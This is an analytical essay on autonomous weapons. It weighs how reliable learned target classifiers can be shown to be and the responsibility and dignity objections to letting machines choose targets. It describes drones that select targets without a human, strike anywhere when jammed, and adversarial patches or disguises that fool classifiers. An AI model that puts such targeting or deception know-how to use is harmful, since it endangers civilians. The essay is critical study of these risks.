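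The United States has made a related case in the UN talks in Geneva, notably in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy. It argued that autonomous functions can help commanders notice civilians, place a weapon more accurately and make munitions deactivate themselves when no longer needed. These advantages are real, since a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead, and a mine that deactivates after a month will not kill a farmer ten years later. But a person can choose the target of an accurate weapon, and a self-deactivating mine is safer because it stops working, not because it chooses its targets. Supporting onboard selection requires evidence that software chooses targets better than people do.

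Software could help a good deal by checking human choices. In early 2026 an American strike hit a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to Cole and Wilkinson, the strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. This would use AI for restraint and keep a person involved. The case gives little support to either side of the argument about onboard selection, since neither the algorithm nor human approval prevented the deaths.

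A fair test of Arkin's claim would compare attacks in which the weapon chose the target with attacks in which a person did, in similar places and against similar targets, and count the civilians harmed for each military target destroyed. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The thousands of Hornet strikes might in principle provide the data. Armies and manufacturers report hits and the number of drones used, but a hit rate doesn't show whether the target was lawful or who was standing next to it. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show that such a weapon can kill civilians, but not whether it does so more or less often than human pilots.

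The data may also be hard to collect. A piloted drone usually sends back video until the last moment, so its owner can see what it struck. A drone without a link sends nothing, and it often destroys its memory when it explodes. The army that launched it may never learn which target it chose unless another drone is watching or someone recovers the wreckage.

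## How reliable can a learned targeting system be shown to be?

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone hit the wall of an apartment building near the station and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Hindustan Times reports that two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries, so the first reports gave only two dead and nine injured.

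The *New York Times* published an investigation of the strike on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack. The specialists concluded that operators had programmed a route to the petrol station and left the software to choose a target there, probably the propane tanks.

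The evidence that nobody was steering is strong, because a drone without an antenna can't receive a radio command. It is less certain what the software was looking for. Outlook India (2026) says only that the software "appeared" to use visual recognition, and notes that this assessment came from Ukrainian officials and specialists and that Russia had not publicly confirmed it. The reporters photographed the computers inside two AI-equipped drones, but according to Meduza the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Three days before the strike, DSnews carried a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military technology specialist, that Russia had begun using an autonomous AI version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. This earlier report supports the Ukrainian account because it shows that officials did not invent the explanation after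 the deaths, although the warning also came from the Ukrainian side.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station it was meant to hit. If so, its classifier may have worked while its steering failed, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem. Such a test also measures only how well a classifier finds what its makers told it to find, not whether they chose well. Had everything worked, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, because people had chosen that category of target.

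### Why a high test score can mislead

Even for recognition alone, a classifier that scores well in tests can make many wrong selections in use, because lawful targets are usually rare among the objects in a drone's camera view. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 objects are lawful targets, and that the classifier detects 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It would flag 19 targets and about 20 other objects, so roughly half of its selections would be wrong.

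This classifier labels about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent. A program that never flagged anything would label 980 correctly and score slightly better. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure of a weapon that hunts rare targets. A commander needs to know what share of the flagged objects are really targets. If *b* is the share of targets among all objects, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, that share is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same classifier gives very different results as *b* changes:

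| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 20 | 5% |

Developers often test on roughly equal numbers of targets and other objects, as in the first row. A drone over a town works in conditions closer to those in the last row. For 95 percent of the drone's selections to be correct when 20 of 1,000 objects are targets, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent without missing more targets.

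The problem is worse if the target has left before the drone arrives, because any object the drone selects is then the wrong one. If the false-alarm rate is 2 percent per object and the errors are independent, a drone that examines 100 objects has an 87 percent chance of flagging at least one. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone give up early and come down somewhere harmless.

Ukraine's defences around Kyiv disrupt both satellite navigation and radio control, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026). Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president, said that when jamming affects some of the Russian drones over the city, their standard program keeps them looking for a target until they run out of fuel. Another program makes them strike anywhere, according to Vlasti.net's summary of a *Financial Times* report from December 2026. Over a large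 city, a longer search mostly brings more civilian buildings into view.

Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, wrote that the recognition software on Russia's Geran drones and Dan-T cruise missiles often produces a significant number of false positives and that nobody should ever use it without a human, OBOZ.UA reports. Lee gave no error rate, and probably nobody outside Russia has one. He expects the problem to grow because Russia wants to put AI into more of these weapons in 2027, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

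### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

A classifier usually performs worse in battle than in its test, although the base-rate calculation assumed that it would perform equally well. In training, it learns whatever features separate the labelled pictures, including some that have nothing to do with the object. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand in open fields and most of the tractors stand beside barns, the program may learn partly to tell fields from barns. It will then score well on test pictures from the same collection but fail on a tank beside a barn.

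Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a data shift. The cause may be snow, smoke, a new camera, a lower flight path, or a change in the enemy's equipment. Since 2024, for example, some Russian crews have welded large metal shells over their tanks to protect them from drones, and from above they look more like sheds than tanks. A classifier trained on earlier pictures would have had no similar examples in its training data.

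Bondar's CSIS study of Ukraine gives a rough measure of the gap between combat and optimal conditions. Recognition software there once worked at about 300 metres. It now works at about a kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions. A buyer who saw only a demonstration in good conditions would therefore expect twice the usual range. These figures measure range rather than accuracy, and the study doesn't report how the rate of false alarms changes between the two settings.

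Civilian research has measured the loss of accuracy more carefully. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original ones. Barbu and colleagues tested a larger change the same year with ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects at odd angles, such as a chair on its side, and in unexpected rooms. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

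Broader training recovers much of this loss. In 2021 OpenAI compared an older classifier with CLIP, a model it had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Both labelled 76 percent of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but on ObjectNet the older classifier scored 33 percent and CLIP 72 percent. Two programs with the same test score can therefore differ by almost 40 points when conditions change.

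None of these experiments used military images, so the drop may be larger or smaller for weapons. But they suggest that the size and variety of training data matter a great deal, which is a problem for the cheapest weapons. Hindustan Times describes Russia's approach as a narrow classifier that is trained to recognise a single class of object and can run on a consumer computer. Such small programs are easy to build but may work badly in surroundings missing from their training data. Larger models may work better, but Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that even frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

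### Deliberate deception

Unlike snow or smoke, an enemy deliberately looks for a classifier's weaknesses. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white patches on a stop sign. To a person it still looked like a stop sign with some stickers on it. In video filmed from a moving car, a road-sign classifier misread it as a speed limit sign in 85 percent of the frames. The researchers had full access to the classifier and used that access to work out where to put the patches.

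Defences have improved slowly since then. Developers can include deceptive pictures in training so that the program learns to label them correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this method at a very large scale on a standard set of small pictures, where the best ordinary classifiers get nearly everything right. Their best model labelled about 74 percent correctly after an attacking program had slightly changed the pixels. They estimated that people would label only about 90 percent of such pictures correctly, partly because some of the changes altered what the picture showed, so 90 percent is a fairer benchmark for the model than 100 percent.

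An army that wants to protect a truck has a harder job than these attackers because it can't edit the pixels in the drone's camera. It has to paint or cover the truck so that the deception works from several angles and distances, usually without knowing which classifier the drone uses. Captured weapons make that last problem easier. Ukrainian specialists could read the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia, and an army that can read a classifier can study its mistakes. Encryption makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for investigators to establish after a strike what the weapon was searching for.

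Cruder deceptions can work too. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, retells a story from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detection system on marines who walked around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach it unseen, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed a moving box, but the system had learned only what walking people look like.

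The anecdote doesn't prove that people are always harder to fool than software. According to CSIS, AI software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, though the study gives no success rate. People and software seem to make different mistakes, so a system that needs both to agree would be harder to fool into a wrong attack than either alone. But a weapon that has lost its link to its operator has to rely on the software.

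A 1 percent error rate in testing applies only to the situations the testers chose. An enemy who finds a reliable way to deceive the weapon will use it every time, and the error rate may then be close to 100 percent.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose an army tests a weapon *n* times under realistic conditions and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the largest remaining *p* is about 3/*n*, and the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that.

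Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. The classifier in the base-rate example also needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, for 95 percent of its selections to be correct.

Published tests are far smaller than this. In the Ukrainian test of seven companies' guidance systems in September 2026, a team could pass by hitting the vehicle on its first two attempts. Two successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 78 percent. The ministry may have had other evidence about the systems it recommended. It was also choosing products that a pilot would still aim.

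Combat trials can be even less informative. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of a battlefield test two years earlier, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Even ten trials without an error could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate as high as 26 percent. This test could show that the drones killed people, but because no target counted as wrong, it could not show whether they could tell whom to spare.

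Testing on recorded pictures is much cheaper than flying drones, and an army could easily collect 3,000 pictures of tractors, but making them independent is difficult. A two-minute video of one tractor contains about 3,000 frames. If the program mistakes that tractor for a tank, it will probably do so in most of the frames, so the video is closer to one independent trial than to 3,000.

The same problem arises on a test range. Suppose testers show the weapon 100 objects on each of 30 days, and objects seen on the same day share light, weather and ground. If results within a day have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. A test with no failures would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, rather than below 0.1 percent. The correlation here is invented, but testers can estimate the real one by comparing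 how much results vary within days and between days.

Simulation lets testers run millions of trials cheaply, in any weather they choose. It is good for finding faults, and a weapon that fails in a simulator should not be deployed. A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability, because a simulated town contains only what its programmers put in it. If they never thought of a tank with a shed on its back, the weapon will not be tested on one.

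Statistics can't establish a failure rate for situations nobody sampled, however many trials are run. This is true of all testing, including that of human recruits. But armies have long experience of how people behave in unfamiliar situations, and much less of how classifiers do.

### When every copy fails at once

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 weapons are in use every day, each with a 1 percent chance of error. If the errors are independent, about ten weapons fail each day, and more than 20 fail on only one or two days in 1,000. But suppose all 1,000 run the same software, which works perfectly except in a certain kind of haze, where it always fails. If that haze occurs on one day in a hundred, the average failure rate is still 1 percent, but all 1,000 weapons fail on the same day.

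Both fleets average ten failures a day. The first fleet's commander can plan for ten and will notice if the number rises. The second sees a perfect record for weeks, perhaps sends the weapons closer to towns as a result, and gets no warning before they fail. Tests can also miss the problem, because three thousand trials without a failure on clear days would not show how the weapons perform in the haze. Testers would need about 300 days of independently varying weather to claim that such a condition occurs on fewer than one day in a hundred.

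Scharre gave the best-known account of this risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which he wrote after leading the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. He points out that one soldier may misread a situation and kill someone, while another may read the same situation correctly. Copies of a program share the same flaws and respond to the same input in the same way, so each may repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes. Scharre therefore compares weapons by both how often they fail and how much damage they could do before a person regains control. At worst, he argues, a fleet of autonomous weapons could kill large numbers of civilians or its own side's troops.

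Scharre supports this with the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from failures such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a system with many closely connected parts, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and testing can make such accidents rarer but can't eliminate them. One of Scharre's examples is the American Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. People were supervising the batteries, so the case also shows that automation can mislead the people overseeing it.

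The comparison with people somewhat understates how often people fail together. Soldiers with the same bad map or false intelligence will make the same mistake, and the deaths at the school in Minab seem to have come from such an error. But autonomous weapons can carry out more attacks before anyone questions the mistake. A weapon that checks only for the shape of a building can't refuse to attack, as a pilot sent to bomb a barracks could, because there are children in a playground.

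Shared software also lets engineers correct a flaw in every copy with one update once they understand it, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one to correct a habit. But someone has to notice the flaw first, which is hard when a drone sends back no data before it explodes.

An army could also mix programs from different companies. If ten programs each ran 100 of the weapons, and each failed completely on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be negligible. But on about one day in ten, at least one group of 100 would fail. Mixing replaces rare disasters with smaller, more frequent ones. It works only if the programs fail for different reasons, and programs that learned from the same pictures may fail for the same ones. Outsiders can see only the hardware of Russia's weapons. Ukrainian intelligence says that Nvidia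 Jetson computers have been found in the V2U, in a version of the Shahed attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile, according to Hindustan Times. Shared hardware would make it easier to copy a classifier from one weapon to another, but it doesn't show that they use the same one.

### Which uses can the evidence support?

Defenders of onboard selection, such as Arkin in his comparison of robots with soldiers, point out that people make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them. Demanding a proven error rate of 1 in 1,000 from software would be unreasonable if the people it replaces do far worse.

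This reply is strongest where a person would see only what the machine sees and have seconds to decide, as in defending a ship against missiles. It is much weaker for a planned ground attack, where an officer can compare several sources, wait, or send another drone to look. The base-rate problem also applies to people, since an operator who wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary objects would make the same 20 false selections. But the operator can take a second look and use information that isn't in the picture, such as a report that the army has already left the village.

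Another reply is to limit the weapon to a narrow class of targets that few civilian objects resemble. An anti-radar weapon detects particular military signals, which a farmer's tractor doesn't emit. Large warships differ from most civilian vessels in size, shape and radio emissions, and on the open sea there may be little else in view. Such uses raise the share of lawful targets, which moves the weapon towards the first row of the table, and they also reduce the false-alarm rate.

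Limiting a system to a narrow class of targets helps only if nearly all members of that class are lawful targets. Propane tanks are a narrow class and quite easy to recognise, but they stand beside homes and petrol stations. The limit also does nothing to protect bystanders. It therefore works reasonably well for ships at sea, incoming missiles and isolated military radars. It works badly for trucks, because armies and civilians use the same models, and worst for people. A farmer with a spade and a soldier with a rifle can look alike from the air, and a soldier who is surrendering may look almost the same as one who isn't.

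Owners can also restrict where and for how long the weapon searches. If a drone may attack only inside a strip of trenches that civilians left months ago, it will encounter few tractors or other civilian vehicles, so even a mediocre classifier will make few false selections. This reply probably covers more land warfare than any other, including much of the front line in Ukraine. It works only if the civilians have gone and their absence can be confirmed, and if the drone can determine its position when satellite navigation fails. The Zaporizhzhia drone also had a restricted destination, but it was a petrol station in an inhabited city. Restricting the area also doesn't protect friendly troops who have moved into it.

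Developers usually respond to data shift by retraining the model. CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition models need continuous updates with real battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its methods of evasion. An army that collects video every day can retrain its classifier to recognize the new metal shells within weeks. Retraining works when the change is gradual or has already been seen, and when the weapon's owners get images back, but it can't help the first drone that encounters a new disguise.

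Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it changes the values that all the program's decisions depend on. An update that teaches the program to recognise armoured sheds may make it flag real sheds more often. Testers can catch some of these errors by rerunning the old pictures overnight, but those pictures show only the old conditions, and testers have to start the flight trials again. Updates are becoming very easy to make. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight. If an army updates its targeting software every week and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each version, it needs about 3,000 new realistic trials a week.

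## Is it wrong to let a machine choose, even if it is accurate?

Even if an army ran all those trials and showed that its weapon chose targets more accurately than its soldiers, some critics would still forbid it. They raise two objections that better engineering would not answer. One is that nobody could fairly be blamed when the weapon killed the wrong people. The other is that a machine should not choose who dies, however rarely it errs.

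### The responsibility argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known statement of the first objection. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom prosecutors should charge instead. His argument has five steps:

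1. Nobody may fight a war by means that typically leave no one who can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does, because they neither predicted nor controlled its choice.
3. The officer who launched it didn't control its choice either.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. So armies may not use such weapons.

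Sparrow argues that someone must answer for killings in war, mainly as a matter of respect. He says that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why. He adds that courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

Sparrow's premise can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that piloted drones would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous ones 40, but that nobody could answer for those 40. Under Sparrow's premise, the army should use pilots, and 60 more civilians would die. He could reply that armies that never face prosecution grow careless, so the 40 would soon rise. That may be true, but his argument would then depend on casualty figures again. If he relies on respect alone, he has to explain why respect for the 40 outweighs the lives of the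 other 60.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. First, a maker may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, so the responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. Second, a machine that learns from experience will eventually make choices its makers could not foresee, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The first reason only moves the responsibility to the officer. The second doesn't fit today's weapons, because their training ends before anyone launches them.

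Under product liability law, a manufacturer could be held liable without proof of carelessness. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, described practical obstacles to this in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. So many people build such a weapon that probably none of them understands how all its parts interact, and victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so. American arms makers also have a special defence, because since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), courts have generally protected contractors who built equipment to specifications the government had approved. A successful claim would compensate victims and give the manufacturer a reason to test, but it would not provide the answerable person Sparrow wants, because strict liability does not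 depend on fault.

### Can the officer take the blame?

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will hit, launching it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks existing weapons are like this. His objection applies to a future machine that makes its own choices, which the orders it receives influence but don't determine.

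Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment. The comparison seems to weaken his argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what these weapons do. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. The judges did not have to find that he controlled what each child did, because enlisting and using them was itself the crime. Similarly, an officer can be to blame for releasing a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict.

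Command responsibility, the obvious legal tool, is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine has no guilty mind, so it can't commit the crime this doctrine requires. Heyns also questioned whether commanders would understand the software well enough to foresee what it would do. But prosecutors don't need this doctrine when the officer's own decision was criminal. An officer who sends a weapon into a town, knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, has launched an indiscriminate attack. The legal scholar Duncan Hollis says in Reason's *Killer Robots* that states and the people who represent them are already supposed to answer for war crimes by their forces, and could answer for unleashing robots too.

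If the Ukrainian account of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia is right, people programmed a drone to fly to a petrol station in an inhabited city and find something there to attack. Blaming them requires no new theory of responsibility, although arresting them would be harder.

Blame is harder to assign when everyone was careful and the weapon failed in a way that no reasonable tester would have foreseen. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, as can also happen when people make the decision. The law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, and none of the *Vincennes* crew stood trial for shooting down the airliner. But the explanation that relatives can get is different with a machine. Investigators could question the *Vincennes* crew and read the ship's records. Heyns proposed in 2013 that armies might have to name a responsible person before launch, fit recorders, and review the footage after every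 lethal use. The last two conditions would be hard to meet with a cheap drone that has no data link and destroys its own memory.

Another proposal is to split responsibility among everyone involved. This matches how armies build and use weapons, and it allows more blame for those who had more control. However, Heyns later warned that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose nearly the opposite, that a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

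The blank check partly meets Sparrow's first premise, which requires only that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". It is less convincing as justice. If a general volunteers to go to prison for an accident she could not have prevented, the victims' relatives have someone to hold responsible, but she is not to blame. Its main value is probably as an incentive, because a general who has to sign for a weapon will want to see the test results first.

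Few people would put the machine itself on trial. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that could move others to pity, so destroying a drone isn't punishment. If engineers built a machine that could suffer like that, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of using robots.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that Sparrow's case depends on an incoherent idea, a machine that chooses freely enough to relieve the officer of blame but not freely enough to deserve blame itself. Sparrow would say that children show such a middle position is possible, but nobody has shown that a drone with an image classifier occupies it.

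The 2026 paper by Lundgren and Wood suggests a simpler reply. They reject any definition of autonomy that makes a weapon impossible to control, understand or predict, because it prejudges the debate. They don't direct this at Sparrow, but it fits his argument. He holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, so the missing responsibility follows from his definition. A drone running a fixed program isn't autonomous in that sense, though it may well be in the Pentagon's. His argument is therefore a weak objection to the drones armies are launching now, although it would be a serious one if they had machines that were autonomous in his sense.

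### The dignity argument

The second objection concerns the rights of the person killed. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that a human must make an informed and considered decision each time a life is taken. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compares this with a trial. A defendant has a right to a judge who can ask whether a rule fits the case, and even a program that always reached the same verdicts as a good judge would not satisfy that right. If software learned to tell civilians from soldiers better than people can, he would use it only to advise soldiers. He also thinks it is not enough for a person to press the button, since someone without time or information "may be no better than an automaton".

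Heyns (2017) extends the argument to enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill, and compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to mandatory death sentences because the legislature chooses death for everyone who meets certain criteria before anyone has looked at the particular person. In his view, someone who programs a weapon to attack whatever matches a profile does much the same. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms reduce people to data points, and that a machine can't understand the value of a life because it isn't alive.

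Heyns's comparison with the death penalty has a weakness. A court must look at each defendant and punish people for what they have done, whereas the law of war lets an enemy attack soldiers for being soldiers, whatever they have done. The comparison is stronger the more human rights law governs the battlefield, but how far it does is disputed. Heyns held that human rights law continues to apply in war, though the law of war determines what it requires there. In *Examining the jus ad bellum*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) draw on what they call African freedom values to question the separation between the law on starting wars, the law on fighting them and human rights law.

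### Shells, mines and the people at risk

An obvious reply is that shells and mines don't understand the value of life either. In a later article, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds that the supposed moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

Mines are not much of a problem for the critics, who condemn them too. Heyns gave the lack of human judgement as one reason for the ban on landmines, and Sparrow thinks nobody takes responsibility for whom an anti-personnel mine kills. Artillery is a harder case, because gunners often fire at a square on a map and kill people whom nobody on their side has seen. The critics can reply that a person still chose where the shell would land. But if it is enough that someone considered the attack as a whole, then an officer who sends a drone to search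 one small field for ten minutes seems to have done enough too.

Heyns comes close to accepting this, since he requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not for every release of force. Asaro requires a decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, so he would have to condemn much ordinary shelling or explain how it meets that requirement. Once both sides accept that the projectile need not understand anything, they mostly disagree about how specific the human decision has to be.

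Another reply is that people under attack may care more about how much danger they are in than about how targets are chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman living near the front has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year if pilots choose the targets, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if machines do. She would probably prefer the machines. If nearly everyone in her position would agree, it is hard to argue that using them insults her.

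Heyns's first answer is that knowing a machine might kill you makes life worse even if it never happens, and that being killed by a machine is a worse way to die. Some people surely feel this way, but the woman in the example could weigh that feeling herself and still choose the lower risk. His second answer is that a human can show mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled American bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. A weapon that uses all the force the law permits would not have spared it. Heyns admits that in many cases a person about to be attacked has no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but even a remote pilot sometimes gives them that chance. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera, and the crew led him to their lines.

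Mercy saves lives, so a comparison of risks should already include it. If human soldiers spare enough enemies to outweigh the civilians they kill out of fear or carelessness, the comparison will favour people. Mercy is a good reason to count the deaths of soldiers as well as civilians, but it doesn't show that letting machines choose would be wrong if they still killed fewer people.

Other critics of the dignity argument think the word "dignity" is too vague to settle the question. Sharkey (2018) summarises several of them. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that living under the threat of unpredictable weapons can cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but denies that letting a machine choose violates it in itself. Piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread. Ariadna Pop, whose *Autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) collects many of the dignity claims, points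 out that if dignity means the capacity to govern one's own life, any weapon that harms a person violates it.

These replies all concern the victim. Sharkey also describes a version of the argument based on the attacker's duty to make a considered judgement before killing, and the woman's preference doesn't release anyone from such a duty. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises those who carry it out as well as those they kill, because it turns killing into an authorised routine, which erodes moral restraint. This seems the most promising form of the argument, since it explains why an army should care about the process even if its victims don't. But it rests partly on a prediction about how soldiers and officials will behave, so it would be weaker if commanders who launched autonomous weapons proved as careful as those who approved each strike.

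### Can a commander judge in advance?

Under the law of war, how specific a decision must be becomes a more practical question. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break the other rules. Critics say that all this takes human judgement at the moment of attack. Defenders reply that a commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by limiting what the weapon attacks, where and for how long.

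In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a field four kilometres across. Scouts have watched the field all morning and seen no civilians. The drone will search for thirty minutes, attack only tanks and land in the field if it finds none. The commander has applied distinction by choosing tanks, and proportionality by choosing a place with no civilians to harm. Heyns agrees that such an attack can be lawful, but he attributes this to the person who chose the terrain and doubts that the machine is fully autonomous. Under the American definition the attack is autonomous because nobody selected the particular tank, so part of the disagreement between Heyns and the defenders is about what counts as autonomous.

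Whether a tank crew is surrendering still has to be judged at the time of the attack. The crew may climb out with their hands up, and the law protects people who have clearly surrendered. A pilot watching the video might notice them, but a classifier trained to find tanks would detect only the tank. The commander could reduce this danger by making the drone break off when it detects people outside the vehicle, but it would then also spare crews who have only stopped to repair a track.

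How long an earlier judgement stays valid depends on how quickly the facts change. If civilians arrive at random at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that none has arrived after *t* hours is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. If one person crosses a field every ten hours on average, the chance that it is still empty is 95 percent thirty minutes after the last check and 55 percent after six hours. On a town street where someone passes every minute, the chance falls to 37 percent after one minute.

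Now the commander sends the same drone into that town. The tanks are still lawful targets, and a good classifier may find them as reliably as before, so distinction is only a little harder, but proportionality is much harder. A tank may stand beside a bakery that is empty at four in the morning and has a queue outside at eight. The tank's military value changes too. Destroying a tank that is leading an assault may justify more risk to bystanders than destroying one with a broken engine. Heyns doubts that programmers can reduce this weighing of military value against risk to bystanders to software, since military lawyers explain it in terms of common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do.

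The commander could use a cruder rule instead, such as forbidding any strike within fifty metres of a building or a visible person. Software can apply that rule without weighing anything, and it may protect civilians more than the law requires. But the drone would hardly ever attack in a town. Commanders would be under pressure to reduce the distance to twenty metres, which would again endanger people indoors, whom the camera can't see.

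Lawyers generally assess proportionality for an attack as a whole and not for each shot, which supports the case for autonomous weapons. Armies also accept some delay between judgement and impact, as a cruise missile may fly for an hour before it reaches the building someone chose. But the missile's planners can study that building and its neighbours. A commander who sends a drone to search a whole town for a day is approving strikes beside thousands of buildings, and can't have considered what each strike would do. Judgement in advance is enough when the relevant facts will probably hold until the strike, which is often the case in open fields but almost never during a day-long search of a town.

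### Weapons aimed at objects and weapons aimed at people

Some critics would accept autonomous weapons that attack military equipment but reject those that attack people, because a person can stop being a lawful target within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, and it will still be one in half an hour.

Whether a person is a lawful target can also depend on intentions that a camera can't record. The law allows attacks on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance that Asaro sets out, the person's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against the other. A man who fires a rifle at soldiers trying to rob his family fails the last test because he is defending himself, so he remains a civilian even though he looks like a fighter from the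 air.

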